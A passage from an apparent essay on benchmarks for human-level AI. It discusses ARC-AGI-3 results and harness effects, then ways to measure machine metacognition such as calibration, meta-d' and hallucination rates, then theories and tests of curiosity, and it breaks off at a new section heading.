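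Even the new baseline does not represent the median person, because it includes only people who completed the level. In the game that only 2 of 14 people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. A person who matched the baseline on the first four of six levels and then gave up would score 48 per cent. A score of 100 per cent therefore represents a player who completes every level about as quickly as the people who succeed at it, which few people do.

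The choice of games also affects the comparison. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's report on the previous competition, describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Choosing problems this way is good for finding what machines lack, but it leaves out problems that are easier for machines than for people. Burnell and colleagues want a test battery to include both kinds, because a test with only one kind can reveal a gap but exaggerates its size.

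### From below 1 per cent to 100

The best system at launch scored 0.5 per cent. If every game had six levels, a model could score about the same by completing only the introductory level, at the human rate, in one game out of ten. Nine months after launch, several systems scored above 70 per cent.

| Date (2026) | System | Standard harness | Developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
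| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the December figures come from Faisal.

The two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the foundation's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its reply and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The adapter uses memory features that the developer built for the model. OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

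OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI enabled settings that retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game had finished it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the model at six levels of reasoning. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. When the model could keep its earlier thoughts, it hardly mattered how much it reasoned at each step. Running it this way also cost less, because it didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly.

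The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the lower score to the benchmark's standard harness and the higher one to OpenAI's adapter. But the human players remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer in this respect. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, because they all play under the same conditions. Which score counts as Astra's depends on whether the test-taker is the model alone or the model with its memory system.

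The memory system also differs from software written for these games. In the foundation's early tests, outside researchers designed harnesses around three public games and tried them on the others. A harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. Zeng and colleagues later reported 99 per cent on the public games using Claude models and a harness that has them write each game's rules as a program. When one model scored below 80 per cent on a game, they ran a second model and kept the better result. Because the public games are easier and available for practice, the 99 per cent score is much weaker evidence of generalisation than Astra's score on private ones.

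### The prediction about efficiency

The designers had expected machines to complete the games eventually but to need many more actions than people. Running with the adapter at its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6 per cent and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average, it needed about half as many. ARC Prize acknowledges that its expectation was wrong for systems of this kind. Models that try actions blindly still waste moves, but a leading model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do.

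Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One plan was a sequence of three short commands for extending or shortening coloured bars. Astra had built a model of the game and used it to plan, as Lake and his co-authors had thought a human-like learner would need to.

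*ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that AI systems reason well only in areas where they have plenty of knowledge, while human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim, because the private games had unfamiliar rules and no instructions. The claim about humans is also doubtful, since Gick and Holyoak's students failed to use an idea they had just read when the setting changed. Nothing in *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that people find new rules easy, as most attempts at even the public games failed.

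However, the technical report correctly predicted that developers would build the most general ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, as they had done with step-by-step reasoning. Astra's adapter is roughly what the report described.

### Computing power, practice and prior knowledge

Critics can object that counting actions leaves out the computation behind each one. A model may generate thousands of words, or test a plan many times internally, before making one move. Astra's run at 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, but they completed fewer than half of the public games, so the cost of a completed game was closer to $35, about a tenth of Astra's. ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

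Whether this matters depends on what "efficient" means. Chollet's formula counts information and leaves out computing, time and energy, although he suggests that researchers could add them. Astra was more efficient than people by that standard, because it learned from less experience of the games, but it was not more efficient in money or energy. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the benchmark measures efficiency only by the number of actions.

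Good results do not require high cost, though. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. It used an open model that Frieder had compressed to fit. The agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. Much of this design was specific to the competition, which shows that preparation by people can replace a good deal of computing. The foundation keeps such systems off its official leaderboard for this reason.

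Preparation is harder to detect inside a model. A developer could have a model practise on thousands of invented games with unexplained rules, which would give it much more relevant experience than an ordinary person before it played the private games. The foundation tried to make this less useful by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. But it can't see what developers use in training, and Astra appeared six months after the public games did.

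The adapter can't explain the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent between July and September, because both scores came from the standard harness. The rise might come from a general improvement in reasoning, from practice on similar games or from both, and an ARC-AGI-3 score alone can't show which. Researchers could investigate this by testing the same model on several independently designed sets of interactive problems that look nothing like coloured grids. If practice explained the improvement, the model should do much worse on those.

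ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of Chollet's denominator, because it counts experience within a game but not what the player already knew. Astra had learned from an enormous amount of text, which probably included descriptions of thousands of games and the code for many of them. Human players also knew about games, and had decades of experience of moving and handling objects. Limiting the games to core knowledge was supposed to make these differences unimportant, but general strategies, such as changing one thing at a time, are useful in almost any game. The result therefore supports the claim that Astra can master unfamiliar games of this type in fewer moves than most people, but doesn't show that it learns more efficiently than they do once prior learning is taken into account.

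### What the games leave out

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as saturating ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its main reason is that the test's games are small, closed worlds. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a fixed, reachable goal. Real work often has neither property. A manager who repeats last year's successful decision may get a different result, and may first have to decide what would count as success.

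The benchmark also leaves out the kind of transfer that Gick and Holyoak studied. Its designers made the games as different as they could, and the score does not depend on whether learning one game helps with the next. Chollet's formula has a similar gap because he assumed, for simplicity, that a system carries over nothing it learned from the previous task. A test of transfer might give a system two games that look very different but share a hidden structure, then compare its results on the second with those of a system that had not played the first. Researchers could give people the same pairs, with and without a hint, and would probably find that many missed the connection.

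Chollet recommended in 2019 that designers of an intelligence test measure how well its scores predict success on real tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* contains no such evidence for people or machines, so nobody knows whether a system whose score on the games rises from 60 to 100 per cent will also adapt better to a new job.

The foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Low scores can still be evidence against AGI if learning new games is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. When most models were failing, ARC Prize wrote of its human results, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Astra's success removes that evidence but does not show that AGI has been achieved.

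It also means that the ARC-AGI series has never had a score that would count as reaching AGI. The foundation describes each version as measuring the remaining gap between machines and people, and replaces the version when that gap closes. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require players to invent new ideas rather than apply known ones. To compare machines with people on those tasks, the designers will first have to measure how often people invent new ideas when asked.

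## Metacognition as a criterion

Metacognition means monitoring one's own cognitive processes and using the result to control them. For example, someone who plays a game without instructions has to notice when a guess about the rules has stopped working, and then decide whether to test it again or drop it. Metacognition is one of DeepMind's ten faculties. It has practical appeal as a criterion because even an adviser who knows a great deal of tax law needs someone else to check every answer if they can't tell what they remember from what they are guessing.

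### Monitoring and control

In 1990 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a model, still in use, that divides thinking into two levels. The object level carries out a task, such as learning a list of French words, while the meta-level holds a simplified picture of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, as when a student senses that she has learned "pomme" but not "poireau". Control is the flow back to the object level, as when she stops rehearsing "pomme" and returns to "poireau".

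Good monitoring doesn't guarantee good control. In a 1988 study by Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio, students spent longer on the items they judged harder, but the extra time helped them little or not at all.

Psychologists measure monitoring at several points. Just after studying a word, a person can estimate the chance of remembering it later, called a judgement of learning. A person who fails to recall an answer can say whether they would recognise it. Joseph Hart tested these feeling-of-knowing judgements in 1965 with a follow-up multiple-choice question. People picked the right answer more often when they had felt that they knew it. After answering, people can rate their confidence. To measure control, experimenters let people choose what to study and for how long, then check whether the choices follow from their judgements and improve their results.

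Most of these measures rely on self-report. Psychologists usually assume that a report reflects something the person noticed, but that assumption is much weaker for a language model, which was trained on millions of sentences in which people say how sure they are.

### Opt-out tests

Researchers who study animals cannot rely on self-reports. In 2001, Robert Hampton published a test of whether two rhesus monkeys could tell when they remembered something. A monkey saw a picture on a screen, and the picture disappeared. After a delay, on most trials, the monkey could either take a memory test, in which it had to find the picture among four, or decline. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less attractive food pellet. On the rest of the trials, the monkey had to take the test.

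A monkey that declined at random would do equally well on the tests it chose and the tests it had to take. Both monkeys did better on the ones they chose, so they were declining mostly when they would have failed. They also had to choose before the four pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been reacting to how hard the test looked.

The monkeys might still have used an outward cue, such as the length of the delay, to decide when to decline the test. Hampton therefore ran trials with the usual delay but no picture at the start. The monkeys declined more often on these trials, as they should if they were checking for a memory. The experiment doesn't show that they were conscious of checking, but its design works for any system that can choose between two options.

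### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers, so a well-calibrated person is right about 80 per cent of the time when 80 per cent sure. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Suppose someone answers five questions:

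| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Confidence halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes | 45% |
| B | 80% | Yes | 40% |
| C | 70% | No | 35% |
| D | 60% | Yes | 30% |
| E | 40% | No | 20% |
| **Average** | **68%** | **60% correct** | **34%** |

The simplest check of calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy. A person with average confidence of 68 per cent and accuracy of 60 per cent is overconfident by 8 percentage points.

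Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers often use the expected calibration error instead. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers. If one bin covers confidence below 50 per cent and another covers the rest, answer E is alone in the lower bin, with a gap of 40 points. The other four answers have an average confidence of 75 per cent, and three of them are right, so their gap is zero. The error is 1/5 × 40 + 4/5 × 0, or 8 points. But the result depends heavily on the bins. Putting each answer in its own bin gives gaps of 10, 20, 70, 40 and 40 points, and an error of 36 points.

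Sensitivity is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them except D against C, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. This is also the area under the type 2 ROC curve. Each point on the curve uses a different cut-off for "confident" and plots the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. ("Type 1" refers to judgements about the question, and "type 2" to judgements about one's own answer.) A score of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

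Halving every confidence rating does not change the order of the answers, so sensitivity stays at 0.83. Calibration gets worse, because average confidence is now 34 per cent while accuracy is still 60 per cent. Someone who gave every answer 60 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated on these five questions but have a sensitivity of 0.5. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe a more extreme case, in which a participant gives 100 per cent confidence to every right answer and 99 per cent to every wrong one. The participant's sensitivity is perfect, but anyone who took the figures literally would trust all the mistakes.

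A developer can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, as doubling them would in the example, but rescaling can't fix poor sensitivity because the scores lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Meta-d' and the M-ratio

The area under the curve has a flaw as a measure of metacognition, which is that it rises when the task gets easier. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, shows why. Suppose the task is to say whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. In the theory, each sentence produces some amount of evidence along a line, and the person answers "written" if the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The evidence for spoken and for written sentences forms two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"), and the formula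 for it is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the person calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that the person calls written. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, d' is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the cut-off. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 and no bias towards either answer gets 69 per cent of the sentences right, and the area under its type 2 curve is 0.66. For one with a d' of 2, the figures are 84 per cent and 0.80. Both use all the evidence they have, but the second looks much better at judging its own answers because its sentences are easier to tell apart.

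In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed meta-d', the value of d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. Since meta-d' has the same units as d', researchers can compute the ratio meta-d'/d', called the M-ratio or metacognitive efficiency. A 2014 review by Stephen Fleming and Lau helped to make it standard. If d' is 1.68 and meta-d' is 1.26, the M-ratio is 0.75. A value of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answer. Values above 1 are possible if more information arrives after the answer, as when people realise that they pressed the wrong button.

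The M-ratio's assumptions fit questions with two possible answers much better than open-ended ones. Servajean and Servajean also acknowledge recent evidence that the ratio isn't fully independent of how well people do the task or how confident they tend to be.

### What models' stated confidence is worth

Servajean and Servajean measured all these quantities for three language models: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others, with a new conversation for every sentence.

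The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings carried a good deal of information about which answers were right, though less than an ideal observer's would. Correcting for difficulty also mattered, because the areas under GPT-5's and DeepSeek's type 2 curves rose and fell with d', while their M-ratios were similar in all three tasks. In one comparison between models on different tasks, Mistral's ratings of spoken and written sentences had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's ratings of positive and negative ones, but a smaller area under the curve.

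The way researchers ask a model for its confidence affects the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states from the confidence researchers derive from the probabilities it assigns to possible words, and notes that these don't measure the same thing. In 2022 researchers found that models could give well-calibrated scores on multiple-choice questions, but models that have to state a figure mostly overstate their confidence. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used meta-d' to test different rating scales. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than 75 per cent of models' ratings fell on three numbers, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently better metacognitive efficiency, according to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026). A low M-ratio may therefore come partly from the way models use numbers.

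Better reasoning doesn't reliably improve monitoring. Liu and colleagues describe digit-manipulation experiments in which long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made their confidence less informative. Those experiments covered only one kind of task, but they suggest that a metacognition score can provide information that an ordinary test score doesn't.

A system's confidence also has to change with the evidence. In 2025 Pradyumna Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen staged 60 debates between language models and asked each debater privately how likely it was to win. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two estimates should average 50 per cent. They averaged about 73 per cent at the start and 83 per cent by the last round, after each model had read its opponent's arguments. When models debated copies of themselves and had been told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per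 cent, their average estimate still rose to 57 per cent.

### Predicting success, and comparisons with people

A system that delegates or accepts work needs to judge its ability before it starts. Casey Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All were overconfident, although most predicted better than chance. In a further test, models could accept or refuse jobs that carried a penalty for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted jobs they should have refused. The models had adequate control but poor monitoring, the opposite of Nelson and Leonesio's students.

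*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) describes MIRROR, a benchmark that tested sixteen models from eight laboratories. The models predicted their performance on single skills with some accuracy, but all of them failed to predict how they would do on tasks that combined several skills.

Few experiments give people and models the same questions. The best known is by Trent Cash and two colleagues, who compared people with several chatbots on tasks such as predicting American football games, answering trivia questions and identifying sketches. Both groups were often overconfident before a task. The clearest difference was that people lowered their estimates afterwards to fit how it had gone, while the models mostly didn't. One Gemini model predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated it had identified about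 14.

The models did as well as people or better in other respects. Liu and colleagues report that the models' confidence in football predictions distinguished correct from incorrect predictions better than people's did, although such experiments often used fewer than 50 questions. In another study, models were underconfident about a coaching task. Cash and one of his co-authors later found that GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could describe about as accurately as people how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision. Most of the models in these comparisons are at least a generation old, so the results are better evidence of what to test than of how well the best systems now perform.

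Comparisons of calibration can also favour the machine simply because it answers more questions. If a perfectly calibrated person answers ten questions with 70 per cent confidence, the proportion they get right will typically differ from 70 per cent by about 11 points through chance. This gap adds to their measured calibration error. A model that answers 10,000 questions has almost no such error, so researchers need to give both the same number of questions or correct for the difference.

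### Guessing when the answer is unknown

Declining to answer is the machine equivalent of the monkeys' opt-out, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis measures it on a large scale. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's benchmark, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

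The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that weren't fully correct, including the ones the model declined to give. It shows how often a model guesses wrongly rather than admitting ignorance or giving a partial answer. Leading models differed enormously in autumn 2026:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
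| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The figures for Claude, for Argon, and for Carbon at high effort come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and Carbon's lower figure comes from its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Carbon guessed almost three times as often at high effort as at medium, so the rate depends partly on a setting the user can change.

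The rate can also change quickly between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The later figure of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse again, because Artificial Analysis replaced many of the questions in October, removing those that had become too easy.

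A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8 per cent. A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 per cent of the questions right, more than any other model. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must get about 12 per cent wrong. Dividing that by the 21 per cent it didn't get right implies a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent.

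The rate doesn't measure calibration, because the models don't state how confident they are. It doesn't measure sensitivity either. For example, two hypothetical models might each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions.

| | Declines at random | Declines only when ignorant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 60 |
| Wrong | 24 | 24 |
| Declined | 40 | 16 |
| Hallucination rate | 38% | 60% |
| Net score | 12 | 36 |

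The model that declines at random does not distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't, but it has the lower hallucination rate. The other model never declines a question it can answer correctly, and the hallucination rate does not reflect this. The net score ranks the two models correctly, although it combines knowledge and monitoring in a single number.

The rate mainly measures a model's tendency to answer when it lacks the knowledge. That tendency matters to users and is one result of metacognition, but a developer can lower the rate just by making a model more cautious. As in Hampton's forced tests, researchers could make the models answer the questions they had declined, then check whether accuracy was lower on those than on the ones they chose to answer. Researchers would also need to test people on questions from their own fields, since the benchmark ranks models only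 against one another.

### The argument for wise machines

A model could do well on all these tests and still use bad judgement. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) take a wider view of metacognition and argue that weak metacognition explains several of AI's main shortcomings. They start from problems that calculation can't settle, because the values at stake have no common scale, the possible outcomes can't be listed, or the situation is unlike anything the decision-maker has faced.

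People manage such problems with rules of thumb and stories about cause and effect, but these strategies often conflict. Johnson and colleagues imagine a leading heart specialist who could trust her own judgement or defer to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. Both are sensible rules, so she needs some way to choose between them. On their account, metacognition involves seeking out missing information, deciding which strategy suits the case, and checking whether the outcome makes sense, and wisdom consists largely in doing these things well.

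"Imagining and Building Wise Machines: The Centrality of AI Metacognition" argues that machines with metacognition would be more reliable in unfamiliar situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating and safer. For example, a system that recognised a case as unlike its training would lower its confidence and ask for help. The paper also argues that current training does little to develop metacognition, because it usually rewards the output, which can please a human judge even if the system reached it through bad reasoning. It suggests testing wisdom with detailed social dilemmas that are new to the machine, and having people score the reasoning as well as the decision.

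The argument is more convincing as a diagnosis of models' errors than as a claim about what general intelligence requires. A model that invents a legal citation and presents it without a warning lacks knowledge and also fails to monitor what it knows, and more knowledge will never remove every gap. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people and may have needed some monitoring to do so, but nobody has shown that a high score on a metacognition test predicts such results. Liu and colleagues cite cases in which either reasoning or metacognitive sensitivity improved while the other got worse.

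Johnson and colleagues also concede that a wise machine need not think like a wise person. Much of human metacognition exists to ration scarce time and attention, and a computer with plenty of both could work through every option. They also mention that some psychologists believe people explain themselves by looking at what they did and making up a plausible account of why, without observing their own reasoning at all. If so, a machine that explained itself by the same kind of guesswork would have reached the human standard.

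### Confidence without monitoring

Developers can train a model to state accurate confidence without necessarily teaching it to monitor its own answers. For example, a model could learn to write "90 per cent" after school arithmetic and "40 per cent" after questions about minor medieval battles. It would be fairly well calibrated and have some sensitivity, but its confidence would depend only on the kind of question, so it would still write "90 per cent" after getting an easy sum wrong.

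zxsimon, who also entered DeepMind's contest with a metacognition test, raises a related worry. Even if a model has learned to report its confidence accurately, the report may play no part in what it does next. Servajean and Servajean set the question of genuine self-monitoring aside, because someone who relies on a confidence rating needs it to be accurate whatever produced it. That is reasonable for a user who checks the ratings on the job in question. Someone who wants to treat metacognition as a general ability needs to know whether the ratings will stay accurate when the job changes.

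Researchers have several ways to look for monitoring in behaviour:

- **Bets.** A player gains 1 point for a right answer, loses L points for a wrong one, and scores nothing for declining. Answering pays off only if the probability of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent when L is 1 and 75 per cent when L is 3. A player who answers at the lower stake and declines at the higher one is acting as if between 50 and 75 per cent sure. Researchers can compare that with the stated figure, provided that the player is trying to maximise points and isn't unusually cautious.
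- **Delegation.** In a 2025 experiment modelled on research with animals, Christopher Ackerman let models answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate whose accuracy they had seen. Recent models showed some tendency to pass on the questions they would have got wrong, but the effect was limited and depended on the setting.
- **Second chances.** Ackerman also told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them what it had been. A model that can work out what it would have answered should now choose something else. Some models could do this in some conditions.
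- **Changed risks.** Servajean and Servajean told their three models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if wrong. In most cases the models became more reluctant to give that answer. GPT-5 moved its cut-off by enough that a perfectly ambiguous sentence would get the safer answer at least 73 per cent of the time.
- **Impossible tasks.** Upreti and colleagues propose giving an agent problems of varying difficulty, including some with no solution, and watching whether it adjusts its effort and notices unprompted that it is failing.

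If a model responded to the changed risks by switching to the safer answer at random, its answers would become less accurate overall and d' would fall. Servajean and Servajean compared d' between risk conditions 27 times and found a clear change in only four, so the models seem mostly to have switched on sentences where the evidence was weak.

These tests can't rule out that a model has only learned which kinds of question are hard, since such a model would also bet low on questions about medieval battles. Ruling this out requires a comparison with an outside observer. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, and trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the record didn't contain. The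 advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and a later study of models' knowledge of grammar found none.

A more direct approach is to change a model's internal state and test whether it can report the change. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern of activity for a concept to a model while it was running and asked whether anything seemed unusual. The best model detected and named the concept in about a fifth of trials. The prompt gave no clue to the concept, so these successes are hard to explain as learned habits of speech, but the frequent failures show that the ability was fragile.

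Other internal evidence points to a gap between monitoring and control. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which a simple program could predict whether a model would succeed by reading its internal activity, but the model often failed to act on that information. One such program improved decisions about when to use a tool. A poor score on a betting game would underestimate the information available inside such a model but accurately reflect how the model uses it.

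### Matching people or being right about oneself

Most abilities in a test battery have no natural maximum, which is one reason to compare machines with people. In metacognition, by contrast, perfect calibration has an error of zero and an ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1. A researcher can therefore set the threshold at either the human level or the ideal, which can be far apart.

People often fall well short of the ideal. In a 1960 study, people who said they were completely certain of how to spell a word were right only about 80 per cent of the time. A machine that was wrong a fifth of the time when it claimed certainty would match them, but most hospitals probably wouldn't want to use it. Weather forecasters, who give probabilities every day and soon learn the outcome, do much better. When they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. The choice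 between typical adults and trained specialists as the standard therefore matters as much here as it does for drafting contracts.

Difficulty affects the comparison too. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a person and a machine both report 80 per cent confidence on every question in a test, and the person gets 60 per cent right and the machine 95 per cent. The person is overconfident by 20 points and the machine underconfident by 15, even though both reported the same confidence. Researchers could match their accuracy by giving them different questions, but then they would not be taking the same test. The M-ratio avoids part of this problem for sensitivity, but the values of 0.65 to 0.90 that Servajean and Servajean found can't show whether the models reached human level, because no people judged the same sentences.

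A system that is better calibrated than most people passes the human threshold, which is the relevant one for a claim about human-level intelligence. For deciding whether to let a system work unsupervised, its calibration on that particular job matters more than its rank among adults. Neither threshold covers control. To measure control, researchers would have to score what a system does after it finds a gap in its knowledge. It might decline, ask for help or look the answer up. It might also investigate simply to know, and Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curiosity and Metacognition* that this kind of curiosity depends on first noticing the gap.

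## Curiosity as a criterion

Curiosity means seeking information for its own sake. A passenger who checks the timetable wants to catch a train, but one who reads the plaque on a statue may be curious. It is hard to be sure, because almost any information might turn out to be useful. A test of curiosity therefore has to remove other reasons for seeking information, which for a language model may include being instructed to seek it.

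### Three theories of curiosity

In the 1950s and 1960s the psychologist Daniel Berlyne drew two distinctions that researchers still use. Perceptual curiosity is the interest that people and animals take in new sights and sounds, while epistemic curiosity is the desire for knowledge. Specific curiosity is the wish for a particular piece of information, while diversive curiosity is a search for stimulation of any kind, as when a bored patient in a waiting room picks up the nearest magazine. Berlyne thought that people try to keep their arousal in a comfortable middle range, so they look for answers when they face too much novelty or conflict and for something new when they face too little.

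George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity is a feeling of deprivation that people get when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Someone who knows the capitals of three American states probably focuses on those three, while someone who knows 47 is more likely to be bothered by the three they don't know.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Jacqueline Gottlieb developed a third account, in which learning progress is itself rewarding. In this account, a beginner keeps juggling while the catches are getting easier to predict and control, and loses interest when that progress stops.

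All three theories can explain why infants look longest at sequences that are neither very simple nor very complicated, but they differ in other cases. Only Berlyne's predicts that a bored person will look for something to do without having any question in mind. Loewenstein's predicts that curiosity about a fact grows as a person learns related facts and ends when they learn the fact itself, even if it is useless and teaches them nothing about any other fact. The learning-progress account predicts that people will give up on something they can't get better at, such as guessing the next spin of a roulette wheel, even though they are as uncertain about it as before.

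Some evidence suggests that learning progress influences people's choices. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let people choose freely among activities of different difficulty. Desvaux and colleagues report that people used their own success rate to avoid easy activities, and that the statistical models that best fitted their choices included a term for learning progress.

### Testing curiosity in people

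In a 2009 study, Min Jeong Kang and colleagues showed people trivia questions and asked how sure they were of each answer and how curious they were to see the correct answer. Curiosity was lowest when people had no idea or were already certain, and highest in between. This pattern fits Loewenstein's theory better than the simpler idea that more uncertainty always means more curiosity.

In another of their experiments, people could see an answer only by using one of a limited supply of tokens or by waiting. Knowing the answer earned them no reward, yet they used tokens and waited more often for the answers they were more curious about. This is stronger evidence of curiosity than a rating, which requires no sacrifice. The experiment is difficult to adapt for a language model, which loses nothing by waiting. The model would have to give up something it needs for its task, such as points or some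 of a limited number of moves.

Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz studied children too young for such ratings by watching them play. In their 2007 experiment, preschoolers and an adult operated a box with two levers and two pop-up toys. In one group, they always pressed both levers together, so both toys appeared and nobody could tell which lever controlled which toy. In the other group, they also pressed the levers separately. The experimenter then offered each child the same box and a new one. Children who already knew how the old box worked mostly went to the new one, as a simple preference for novelty would predict. Children who had only seen the levers pressed together spent more time with the old one.

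The horizon task, which Robert Wilson and colleagues published in 2014, separates two kinds of exploration. Directed exploration means choosing an option because less is known about it. Random exploration means choosing less consistently, which sometimes leads to a better option by luck. A player faces two slot machines with different average payouts, and the computer dictates the first four plays. The player then makes either one or six free choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a 2025 test of a model built to imitate people in psychology experiments, uses the same design.

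With one choice left, information about the machines has no further use. With six left, it can pay off later. Wilson and colleagues therefore compared the first free choice in short and long games, when players had seen equally much. A simplified version of their formula gives the chance of choosing machine A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R + I)/σ))

Here R is how many more points A has given on average than B, I is a bonus for A if the player knows less about it, and σ is the randomness of the choice. Suppose A gave 50 points on its only play and B averaged 54 over three. If I is 0 and σ is 8, the player chooses A 38 per cent of the time. In a long game, an information bonus of 10 points would raise this to 68 per cent. Doubling σ instead would raise it only to 44 per cent, because more randomness moves the probability towards 50 per cent but never past it. When the computer has made the player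 try each machine twice, the player knows equally much about both, so any extra choices of the lower-scoring one reflect random exploration.

People do more of both in long games. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) reproduced the two effects in pooled data from 1,392 participants. But information helps players earn points in a long game, so the task measures skilled information-seeking more directly than curiosity. It would be better evidence of curiosity if a player gave up points to learn about a machine when only one choice was left.

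### Rewarding a machine for learning

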